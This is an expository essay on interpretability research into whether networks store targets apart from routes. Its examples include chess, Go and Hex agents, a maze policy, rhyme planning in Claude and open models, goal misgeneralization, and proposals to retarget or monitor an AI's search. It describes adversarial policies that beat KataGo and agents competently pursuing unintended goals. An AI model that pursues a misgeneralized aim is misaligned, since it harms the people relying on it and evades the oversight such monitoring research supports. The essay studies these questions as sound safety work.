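Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. To measure it, they borrowed concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a handwritten evaluation function. Each concept gives a position a number for something like the safety of the king or the threats against the player's pieces. If a move *m* changes concept *c* by Δ*c*ₘ, and layer ℓ gives that move the probability *π*_ℓ(*m*), then the layer's preference for the concept is

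Δ*c*_ℓ = Σ *π*_ℓ(*m*) Δ*c*ₘ, summed over all legal moves.

In 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

They then tried to reverse this shift. For each concept, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final preference for it, and averaged that direction over ordinary positions and over all 64 squares. With *v* for the resulting vector, scaled to length 1, and *n* for the average size of the activations at that layer, they replaced the activations *h* at every square with

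*h*′ = *h* + *α* *n* *v*.

The best setting, *α* = −0.5 at layer 13 with only one layer left to run, reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network. On 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. It also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Random vectors did much worse.

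This is good evidence for an evaluation that acts on moves the network has already found. The researchers added the same vector to every square in every position, so it could only change which kinds of move the network preferred, not specify a particular king to attack, piece to win or sequence of moves. They added it after L12H12 had carried information back from the third move, when most of the look-ahead was already complete. Nobody has shown a comparable separation in the Sokoban agent.

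The vector also helped with puzzles in which no layer had ever put the correct move first. In the general set, the network solved 34% of these with the vector, compared with 62% of the forgotten puzzles. Together with the totals, these percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles had never been solved at any layer. The network may have worked out some of these lines without ranking them first, or the vector may encourage captures, checks and sacrifices, which are often right in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested the second possibility and found that concepts more closely tied to such moves tended to work better as steering vectors. But the vector for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than this relationship predicted, so encouraging such moves doesn't explain the whole effect.

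The experiment also doesn't show that the network has an adjustable internal setting for caution. The researchers searched for a direction that would change the choice of move if they pushed the activations along it. Such a direction can exist even if the preference is fixed in the weights, and most of the override does seem to occur in the last feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before that layer.

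The network's final preference in these positions also differs from its training target. The policy head learns to imitate the outcome of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. They suggest that caution is sensible in most of the games the network trained on and carries over to rare positions where it is a mistake. A general preference for safety can outweigh whatever represents the coming mate in those positions, so that representation does not work as an overriding aim.

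In the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 22%, but this rises to 76% after the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low figure to the low probability the network gives that move. When they averaged the winning chances after every legal move, weighted by the network's probability of playing each one, they got 23%. On this account, a win counts towards the value only to the extent that the network is likely to play the line leading to it.

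We would expect this if the network had no separate representation of the win that both heads could use. But the value head reads the last layer, and the override might have erased such a representation by then. Researchers could check this by applying the value head to earlier layers, as Sandmann and colleagues did with the policy head. If the estimated winning chance in positions with forgotten mates were high in the middle layers and then fell, the network would have represented the win before dropping the move.

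### Concepts in AlphaZero

Before this work on Leela, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, they trained linear probes on its activations for concepts that included the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation function. That function is a useful comparison because it keeps the terms separate from their weights, so a programmer can read the weight given to an exposed king and change it.

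A probe for king safety or for a threat of mate, like a probe for checkmate, detects the condition but not the weight the network gives it, so it doesn't show whether AlphaZero seeks the condition or avoids it. Sandmann and colleagues instead measured what the network's choices favour, but a network could favour safe positions without representing safety.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, derived concept vectors from AlphaZero's own preferences, by contrasting lines it chose with inferior ones. In simplified form, if *h*⁺ is the activations for a position in the chosen line and *h*⁻ those for a position in the inferior line, the method looks for a vector *v* with

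*v* · *h*⁺ > *v* · *h*⁻.

Such a vector might represent an aim the chosen lines share, like occupying a weak square in the opponent's position. But it would satisfy the same inequality if it represented only that the position is good for AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's preference determines which line counts as chosen. Selecting examples with a common theme makes the first interpretation more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

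The two readings can be told apart in positions where occupying the weak square is a mistake. If the vector represents the aim, it should still score lines that occupy the square above those that don't, even though AlphaZero rejects them. A vector for the evaluation should instead score the better lines higher, whether or not they occupy the square. Researchers could also add the vector to the activations in these positions. If AlphaZero then occupied the weak square even though this worsened its position, the vector would represent more than how good a position is.

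### Mate or material?

In chess, a target could be a mate against a particular king, the capture of a particular piece, or control of a weak square. The criterion is always winning the game, so a probe cannot find it, but researchers can compare different targets. Puzzles are best suited to studying mates and captures, since a plan to exploit a weak square may take far more than seven moves.

Cruz made part of this comparison by separating puzzles that end in mate from those that don't. The attention head L12H12 carried more information back from later moves in the mating puzzles, while L12H17 was more active in the rest. In some puzzles, L12H12 attended mainly to the squares of a mating line even though the network preferred a different move. This suggests that the head responds to something about mating lines before, or apart from, the decision to play them.

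Cruz concludes that the network generally appears to have mechanisms specific to checkmate, which other positions do not trigger. That is too strong for L12H12, which is also active in puzzles without a mate, though less so. Mating lines also probably contain more checks than other lines, involve different pieces and end sooner. A head that responded to a check near the king would therefore be more active in mating puzzles even if it did not represent mate.

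The puzzles without a mate also differ in what the player gains, which may be a queen, a rook, a pawn or some other advantage. Neither Cruz nor Sandmann and colleagues compared the network's activations across these gains, so their results don't show whether the network distinguishes between "win the queen" and "give mate" when the moves are otherwise alike.

A better comparison would use pairs of positions with the same first three moves. In both, for example, White sacrifices a knight, Black takes it, and White checks with a rook on h4. In one position the king has no escape, so the check is mate. In the other, the king can step aside, and the rook then takes a queen behind the king. A probe for the next three moves should give the same answer for both positions. The researcher would train a second probe to tell the two outcomes apart, then test it on mates and queen wins that involve different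 pieces and parts of the board. This second probe should beat probes of the same size trained on the raw board or on only the decoded moves, including the queen capture.

If the second probe succeeded, the network would have a representation of the outcome that did not depend on one particular route. Ten puzzles that Cruz found would allow a useful further check. In each, two different third moves both give mate after the same first two moves, so the representation of mate should be the same whichever third move the network ranks higher.

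Even then, the code might only describe what will happen. To test whether it guides the choice of moves, the researcher would need positions where one line gives mate and another wins a queen. They would replace the code for mate with the code for winning the queen, leave the activations for the planned moves unchanged, and see which first move the network chose. A switch to the line that wins the queen would show that the code affects the choice. But the network may have already computed both lines, and the edit may only have changed how it ranked them.

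The most informative positions would therefore be ones where White could win either of two pieces, but only the line that wins one of them is decodable before the edit. The researcher would edit the network's activations to make the other piece the target, early enough for the remaining layers to respond. If the moves that win that piece then became decodable in later layers, the network would be using a target to find a route. If the edit changed only the probabilities of lines the network had already found, it would have altered the evaluation.

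## Go and Hex: winning conditions, local fights and changed rules

In Go, researchers can vary the winning condition and look for what else changes in the network, which they cannot do in ordinary chess because its winning condition is the same in every game. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by filling the last empty intersection next to it. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus called komi because Black moves first. Komi is typically 7.5 points, and changing it can change who wins with the same final board.

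In Go, the criterion is to finish with more points than the opponent after komi, and a target could be capturing a particular group or controlling a particular corner. The evidence on Go is thinner than on chess, where Jenner and colleagues decoded a later move from the activations. The Go studies below concern features of a position and predicted results, and none decodes a plan several moves long.

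### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

A ladder in Go is a forced chase. The attacker threatens to capture a group, the defender extends it to escape, the attacker threatens again, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the group can escape when it gets there. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether the attacker should start the chase.

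In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) looked for the mechanism in Leela Zero, an open-source replication of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (not to be confused with the chess engine Leela Chess Zero). The largest version has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and it receives only the recent board positions and whose turn it is. Du generated 50 pairs of boards with a ladder, with a breaker on only one board in each pair. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one.

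Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the network's run on the boards without one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from 40% to about 6%. The next most influential channel produced 15.7%. Information travels at most two points per layer, so in Du's example the breaker cannot affect the ladder move before about the fourth layer. Channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards by then, which is about as early as possible.

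Du writes that the network more or less records its judgement of the ladder in this channel, but another of Du's results suggests a narrower reading. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones, which removed the ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. The channel probably indicates that a stone lies in a certain diagonal direction, and later layers use this when there is a ladder to judge. If so, it doesn't encode the path of the chase or its outcome. It doesn't mark the stones at stake either, since it responds in the same way when no ladder threatens them.

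Later layers, where Du found the computation spread over much of the network, could still represent the group under attack. A researcher could test this by building boards on which the attacker can start either of two ladders, and training a probe to predict which group the attacker will chase. Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, so a probe trained on ladders in one direction that still worked in another would be detecting something other than the route.

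*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used comments on 10,000 games to train linear probes for ordinary Go terms such as "atari", which means that a group is one move from capture. The probes could decode such terms from two networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Probes for these terms don't show whether a network represents what it is pursuing separately from how it will get there, because a group can be in atari whether or not the network is about to capture it.

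### Who will own each point

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has outputs closer to the winning condition. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how its network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from +1 for the current player to −1 for the opponent, and gives a probability for every possible final score. Wu added these outputs to speed up training. A loss alone doesn't show which region the network misjudged, but errors in the ownership map are concentrated in that region. In shorter test runs, a network without the two outputs needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

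If *o*(*x*) is the predicted ownership of point *x* from White's side, White's expected lead is roughly

*L* = Σ *o*(*x*) + komi, summed over all points,

and White wins if the actual lead is above zero. In the terms of successor features, the ownership map belongs with *ψ*, because it describes what will happen. It is a poor guide to what the network is pursuing. A corner that is certain to be White's needs no further effort, and White may deliberately give up another corner to gain more elsewhere.

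Points whose owner is still undecided are better candidates for a target. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures tension on the board by how much KataGo's ownership map changes when different moves are tried. This can show which areas are at stake, but not which of them KataGo is playing for. The maps also come from KataGo running with search, so they don't isolate what the network computes in one pass.

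Networks can develop something like an ownership map without being trained to produce one. In a comment on Du's study, KataGo's developer describes an earlier network that he trained only to predict human moves. A Go player could easily recognise one of its internal features as predicted territory. He found the feature by looking at pictures of the activations and doesn't report altering it, so we don't know whether the network used it to choose moves.

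KataGo's own ownership output has no effect on its play, but its score output does, through the search. The search gives a final lead of *x* points the value

*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*),

where sign(*x*) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *x*₀ is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search, and *b* is the width of the board. The constant *c* sets how much the margin matters, and Wu used 0.4 for most of the main training run. On a full-sized board, finishing ten points above the prediction then adds about 0.12, as much as raising the chance of winning by six percentage points.

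A programmer can set *c* to zero without changing the network, so the preference for a larger margin is separable in the program as a whole. It may not be separable within the network, because the policy head learns to imitate this search, and that training can build the same preference into its weights.

### Changing the winning condition

KataGo's network also receives the rules of the current game as input: the komi, the rule against repeating positions, and whether players may capture their own stones. Of these, only komi changes who wins a finished board. Wu varied it between training games, usually from 4 to 10 points and occasionally far more, so a new komi is not unusual for the network. Because the first layer passes komi to every point of the board, finding it in the activations would be as unsurprising as finding the target squares in a Sokoban network, but researchers could learn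 a good deal from what else changes when komi does.

Suppose the game is nearly over and Black leads by 7 points on the board. With a komi of 6.5, Black wins by half a point and should play safely. With the same stones and a komi of 8.5, Black is losing by a point and a half and has to take a risk, such as attacking a weak white group.

Any network that plays well would change its move, so the change doesn't show which kind of network it is. It is more useful to decode lines of play from the layers before the move output. If the network has only routes and a fixed evaluation, the attack should be decodable at both komis, and only its ranking should differ. If the network has a separate target, the choice of the white group should become decodable at the higher komi before the attacking moves do, and those moves may be absent at the lower komi. If its targets are anchored, every weak group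 should be marked at both komis, and the marking should not distinguish the group that Black attacks.

Because komi reaches every point, many activations will change even when the result doesn't. The researcher should therefore compare the step from 6.5 to 8.5 with the step from 4.5 to 6.5, which leaves Black winning. Steps of two points are best because they don't change another of the network's inputs, which encodes whether komi and board size make the score odd or even. The researcher could then run the network at the lower komi and add, at a single layer, the average change that the higher komi causes there. If this produced the attack only when done at early layers, and new lines then appeared, komi would affect which lines the network builds as well as how it ranks them.

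No one appears to have published this experiment. The closest is an informal one on Leela Zero, which KataGo's developer recalls in his comments on Du's post. Leela Zero always plays with a komi of 7.5, so its inputs for whose turn it is also indicate who receives komi. People entered fractions in those inputs to imitate a smaller komi. As the developer remembers it, the smaller networks gave fairly reasonable outputs and some of the larger ones gave nonsense. Leela Zero's training never included such values, and the developer describes only outputs, so this is weak evidence about what would happen inside KataGo.

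KataGo has also lost games because of a scoring rule. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games by inducing it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass. Under the rules used in these games, KataGo got no points for a large area it had surrounded, because a few enemy stones were still inside. In Wu's training games, players did not have to capture such stones if the surrounding territory was provably safe. KataGo may therefore have passed early partly because the winning condition differed slightly from the one in training, although nobody has examined the activations to check.

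### Connections in Hex

In Hex, two players place stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, and the winner is the first to connect their own two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. There are no captures or draws. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero agent on a 9×9 board and looked for nine patterns that players learn, most of them ways to secure a connection. In a bridge, for example, two stones share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other and still connect the stones.

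Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,500 boards for each pattern and compared them with probes on boards with shuffled cells. They also built 100 boards per pattern to test the agent's behaviour. On boards with patterns that help a player connect, the agent wins only if it replies correctly. By the end of the agent's training, the probes could detect such patterns and the agent could use them to win. No one changed the activations to test whether the agent relied on what the probes found.

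The probes detected a bridge best in the final layers when it was the last link in a winning chain, and in the middle layers when it was isolated but might help later. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the network needs more layers to recognise a winning link, because the whole chain matters, or that a winning link bears more directly on the next move. Either explanation would fit a network that detects an approaching win. But they trained a separate probe for each kind of bridge, and each learned to tell boards with a bridge from boards without one. A probe that distinguished winning bridges from other bridges would be better evidence that the network represents the win.

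Hex would also suit the invariance test. A bridge guarantees a connection before anyone knows which of its two cells will complete it, so the target can be settled while the route is still open. In positions with two possible winning chains, a researcher could train a probe to predict which one the agent will complete. The probe should still work when the opponent's replies force the agent to complete the chain through different cells.

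The agent's criterion for winning is harder to identify. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could pass their tests for connecting patterns by interrupting a chain that the opponent is about to complete. Choosing different boards would not solve this problem, because exactly one player connects their edges in every finished game of Hex, so "connect my edges" and "stop the opponent from connecting" describe the same wins. Separating the two would require changing the game, perhaps by including some cells that neither player may fill.

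The agent was weaker at avoiding dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. At the end of training, it still filled them in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move that leaves the outcome unchanged.

### Groups that look safe

In Go, a group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring. Their second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against a version of KataGo stronger than any human, yet amateur players beat the adversary easily. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

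KataGo's developer has an unconfirmed hypothesis that the network counts eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone, so it counts the same eye more than once when the stones form a ring. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two boards that differ by one stone, with the ring intact on one and broken on the other. A few channels in layer 26 differed strongly between the boards, and retraining KataGo against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way.

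KataGo's winning estimate collapses as soon as the network detects the loss of a large group, which suggests that it values the group but wrongly predicted that the group was safe. Its moves alone wouldn't show this, since leaving the group undefended could also mean that it places little value on it. A probe for "safe groups" would presumably find this faulty prediction, which usually agrees with the actual rules of capture but fails on ring-shaped groups.

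Further training has not fixed the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new ring attacks beat all of them:

| Defence | New attack's win rate | KataGo-style search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 56% | 65,536 positions |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% | 512 positions |
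| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 positions |

The defended networks learned to beat the attacks they had trained against. They failed when the ring or the stones inside it changed somewhat, although a human would find the new versions no harder. This suggests that they learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is safe.

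An intervention on layer 26 could test whether only the prediction is wrong. On a board with a threatened ring, a researcher would take the few channels that differ and give them the values they have when the ring is broken. If the network's estimated chance of winning fell and it moved to defend the group, its evaluation would be working properly when given the right prediction.

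## Networks in which editing a stored target changes the route

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed the activations that mark a target without changing the picture of the maze, and the agent's route changed. In a similar experiment on a language model, researchers changed the word that would end a line of verse, and the words leading up to it changed too. These are the clearest positive results available for comparison with the board games. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test in Sokoban, a more complex game, by putting a false target into an agent's entity channels.

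### A false cheese in a maze

The agent moves through a maze, and reaching a piece of cheese earns it a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the trained network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The network has 15 convolutional layers and chooses each move from the current picture of the maze.

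About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each with a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that track the cheese. They replaced the activations in those 11 with activations from other mazes, and checked the agent's move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The most probable move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

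The 40% may understate the influence of these channels, since a new location often requires the same move as the old one. But the channels carry something besides the location of the cheese. In another check, over every open square of 30 mazes, activations from random mazes changed the move probabilities by 1.26% on average, and activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%.

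In one edit, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of the 32,768 at that layer, setting it to +5.5 in one of the cheese channels. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but in other mazes it ignored the edited location.

They did not report a simple success rate. Instead, they removed the real cheese, aimed the edit at each square of a maze in turn, and calculated

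*P* = ( *π*₁ · *π*₂ · … · *π*ₜ )^(1/*t*),

where *π*ᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step *i* on the direct path of *t* steps. On 13×13 mazes, *P* averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, so they look better than they are. An agent that made the correct move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps would go straight to the target about 1% of the time, and with 0.695 just under 3%, although it could still get there after some wrong turns.

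The edit worked less well for squares further from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Even without an edit, the agent was less likely to visit those squares, and the edit raised *P* at every distance. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably encode the cheese's location too.

### Cheese or corner?

In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which should hardly matter to an agent that has to walk around walls.

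Mini and colleagues also tried to strengthen or weaken each pursuit. They calculated how the activations change when cheese is added to a maze. In 100 mazes, subtracting this "cheese vector" during play made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. The subtraction usually produced the same behaviour as hiding the cheese, so it probably deletes the target instead of lowering its value. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting that vector did not make it less likely.

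This asymmetry would make sense if the preference for the corner is mostly in the weights. The corner was in the same place throughout training, so the network could learn to go up and to the right without storing a target. The cheese moved, and the network has activations that mark where it is. One network may therefore have both a stored target and a preference built into its weights.

The cheese channels are closer to anchors than to a record of what the agent has chosen. When the agent ignores a false cheese, the mark the researchers inserted is still present. A record of the agent's choice would differ between episodes in which the agent is heading for the cheese and those in which it is heading for the corner, but Mini and colleagues did not look for such a record.

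The maze experiments did not decode a route either, so half of the comparison with Sokoban is missing. The mazes have only one path between any two squares, so the target and the walls determine the route. The network could represent the whole path or work out only the next move.

FAR.AI's maze solver shows how a network could turn marked points into a route. It spreads positive values from the two endpoints and negative values from dead ends. A junction appears to pass on a value only after values have arrived along all but one of its branches. That value is positive if any of the arriving values is positive, and negative otherwise. But the endpoints are part of the input image, so moving one would change the path without revealing whether the network had chosen or stored anything.

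### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Here the target is the line's last word, and the route is the words before it. The criterion is that the line should rhyme and make sense.

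To find the target, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's computation using 30 million features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and Claude continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before Claude writes the second line. The "rabbit" features also help produce the word "like", which prepares for the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it.

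Lindsey and colleagues then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 out of 50 if they tried both words in every poem. The count may be slightly too high, since one line they print as a success ends in "hare".

Neither word had to rhyme with the first line. After a line ending in "light", for example, the edit led Claude to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Claude's preference for rhymes seems to affect which words become candidates, but it did not stop Claude from writing towards a word that didn't rhyme.

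This is stronger evidence for a separate target than any of the board-game results. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

### Do other language models plan rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outside researchers cannot reproduce the result directly because Claude's weights are not public. They looked for similar planning in 23 open models. To change the rhyme, they took the average difference between activations for first lines with one rhyme sound and those for first lines with another, and added it to the model's activations. This worked in every model when they did it at the last word of the first line, and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. At the line break,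 the effect was pronounced only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Where the edit is made matters because the last word of the first line determines what the second line has to rhyme with. Editing the activations at that word is rather like showing a Sokoban agent a board with a target square in a different place. Editing at the line break is a better test of whether the model has already stored a target of its own.

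In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes can decode at a poem's line break with what language models use. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe at the next token. But when they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of lines. The other models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems. Ma and Rui also counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the line break may hold a rhyme sound rather than a chosen word.

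*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which shares an author with the Claude study, distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which it also causes a context that prepares for that word. In the larger Qwen-3 models tested (8 and 14 billion parameters), changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words did.

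This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who removed the first line and asked each model to fill in the last word again. The altered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. But Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words before it. They did find clearer planning over a single word. The 14-billion-parameter model represents "accountant" before it writes "an", and suppressing that representation makes "an" less likely.

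Smaller models seem to improvise their rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, given the same first line as Claude, also produced a rhyme with "habit" but showed no evidence of having planned the rhyme.

In the most direct challenge, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of 720 lines, inserting a word's features there made it the *first* word of the line 703 times but did not redirect the rhyme at the end. In a second test, which did not depend on finding the right features, Jacopin replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement.

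Jacopin thinks these results limit how far the Claude finding generalises but don't refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B responds to edits at the line break while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly does.

### How the two cases do on the four tests

| Test | Cheese in the maze network | End word in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
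|---|---|---|
| Timing | Unknown: the location is present halfway through the network, but nobody decoded a route | Passes in about half of the poems, where candidate words are active before the line begins |
| Invariance | Mostly passes: activations from mazes with different walls but the same cheese location rarely changed the move | Probably passes: a feature for "green" found in one poem also worked in others |
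| Writing in | Partly passes, with weaker effects further from the usual path | Passes in 70% of cases |
| Repair | Not tested | Not tested |

The invariance result for the maze network is stronger than it may look, because changing the walls usually changes the route to a given square. The network can therefore use the same marks to reach the cheese by different routes.

A researcher could run the repair test by forcing Claude to write an unexpected word in the middle of the line and checking whether it still reached the planned ending. Something similar happened by accident in the smaller models. One of Jacopin's edited lines, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the inserted word and still ends with the poem's original rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that when they gave a model the beginning of a line written for a different rhyme and stopped steering, it returned to the original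 rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. But the first line was still in the model's context, just as the target squares stay visible to a Sokoban agent after a wall appears, so the recovery doesn't require a stored target.

### Why these targets were easier to find

Both targets vary between episodes, so representing them is useful to the network, and researchers have examples to compare. Other networks of the same design, trained with the cheese always in the corner square or in a two-by-two block there, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. This evidence is only behavioural, but it fits the idea that tracking a target is of little use to a network when the target hardly moves.

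The targets also have their own activations. Each cheese channel is a map of the maze, so a researcher can edit the activation for a chosen square. In Claude, the candidate words are active at the line break, before Claude writes any of the words they will influence. If the same activations had represented both the target and the route, a researcher could not have changed one and observed the effect on the other.

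Finally, the network can identify these targets before it works out a route. The cheese is visible in the input image, and the end of the first line narrows the choice of rhymes. Sokoban's target squares have all of these advantages, and researchers found channels that represent them. The assignment of boxes to targets also varies, but it has no obvious location in the network, and the agent may settle it only by completing the routes. In chess, a network may have to find most of the moves before it can detect that they lead to mate, so there may be no early stage at which it represents the mate without the route.

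## What each answer means for finding an agent's objective

The maze network that sometimes ignores the cheese comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained agent generally ran past it to the end.

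The agent had always been rewarded for getting the coin, and it was still good at getting through the level. But getting the coin and going right had required the same moves in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were.

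This kind of failure worries safety researchers more than incompetence does, because a capable agent with the wrong aim can cause outcomes that an incompetent one never would. Decoding the agent's plan during training would not have exposed the wrong aim either, since every successful plan would have ended at the coin.

### What behaviour in training can show

Researchers would like to find the agent's mesa-objective, but its moves reveal only the behavioural objective that Hubinger and colleagues distinguish from it. Langosco and colleagues write the inference from behaviour with Bayes' rule. In simplified notation, for an observed series of moves *τ* and two candidate objectives *R*₁ and *R*₂,

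P(*R*₁ | *τ*) / P(*R*₂ | *τ*) = [ P(*τ* | *R*₁) / P(*τ* | *R*₂) ] · [ P(*R*₁) / P(*R*₂) ].

If both objectives predict the same moves in every training level, the first ratio on the right is 1, so more training episodes would not help the researcher decide between them.

An objective inferred from a network's value head may not explain the agent's moves, even though that head predicts reward. Langosco and colleagues found, for example, that their CoinRun agent's policy had learned a direction as its proxy for the coin, while its value head had learned a location.

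### Replacing a stored target

If a network stored its target separately from the route, a monitor could read the target before the agent had worked out how to get there, and stop the agent if necessary. Developers might also be able to replace the target and let the network find the new route itself.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, bases a proposal called "Just Retarget the Search" on this second possibility. A researcher would find the AI's internal concept for something worth pursuing, such as what the user intends, then find the AI's internal search process and set that concept as its target. Wentworth assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and a general-purpose search that can work towards many different ends.

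If both hold, Wentworth argues, the method completely removes the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on. Someone would still have to choose the right objective. He adds that researchers would probably have to write the objective in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the procedure throughout training. He would not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

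In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, doubts the second assumption. A network can't compare an astronomical number of plans, so it may compare ten and choose the best. Most of the planning then happens when the network comes up with those ten, and a new rule for choosing among them won't help much if they all serve the old objective. Shah also prefers methods that still work when researchers understand only part of the network. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out that the other's computation involves pathogens, even if nobody could locate a search process.

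Wentworth replies that many shortcuts in search do not depend on the objective. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide between any two points. Another commenter gives the chess program Stockfish as an opposite example. Its search would also work for maximising the number of pawns, but its shortcuts for recognising a winning move and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted system might therefore work but lose to systems that kept their specialised shortcuts.

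The Sokoban circuit has parts of both kinds. The kernels that extend a route would be useful for taking a box to almost any square, but the heuristics that keep boxes from getting stuck are useful only if stuck boxes are bad. If someone retargeted the agent to push boxes into corners, the kernels would help and these heuristics would interfere.

The first assumption also has critics. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a 2024 post, accepts that an AI may have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but argues that these could be very fuzzy. Sokoban avoids this problem because a square has an exact location, whereas a concept like "what the user intends" is harder to pin down. If an edit selected a poor version of that concept, the AI could search competently for the wrong thing.

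### A target is not a criterion

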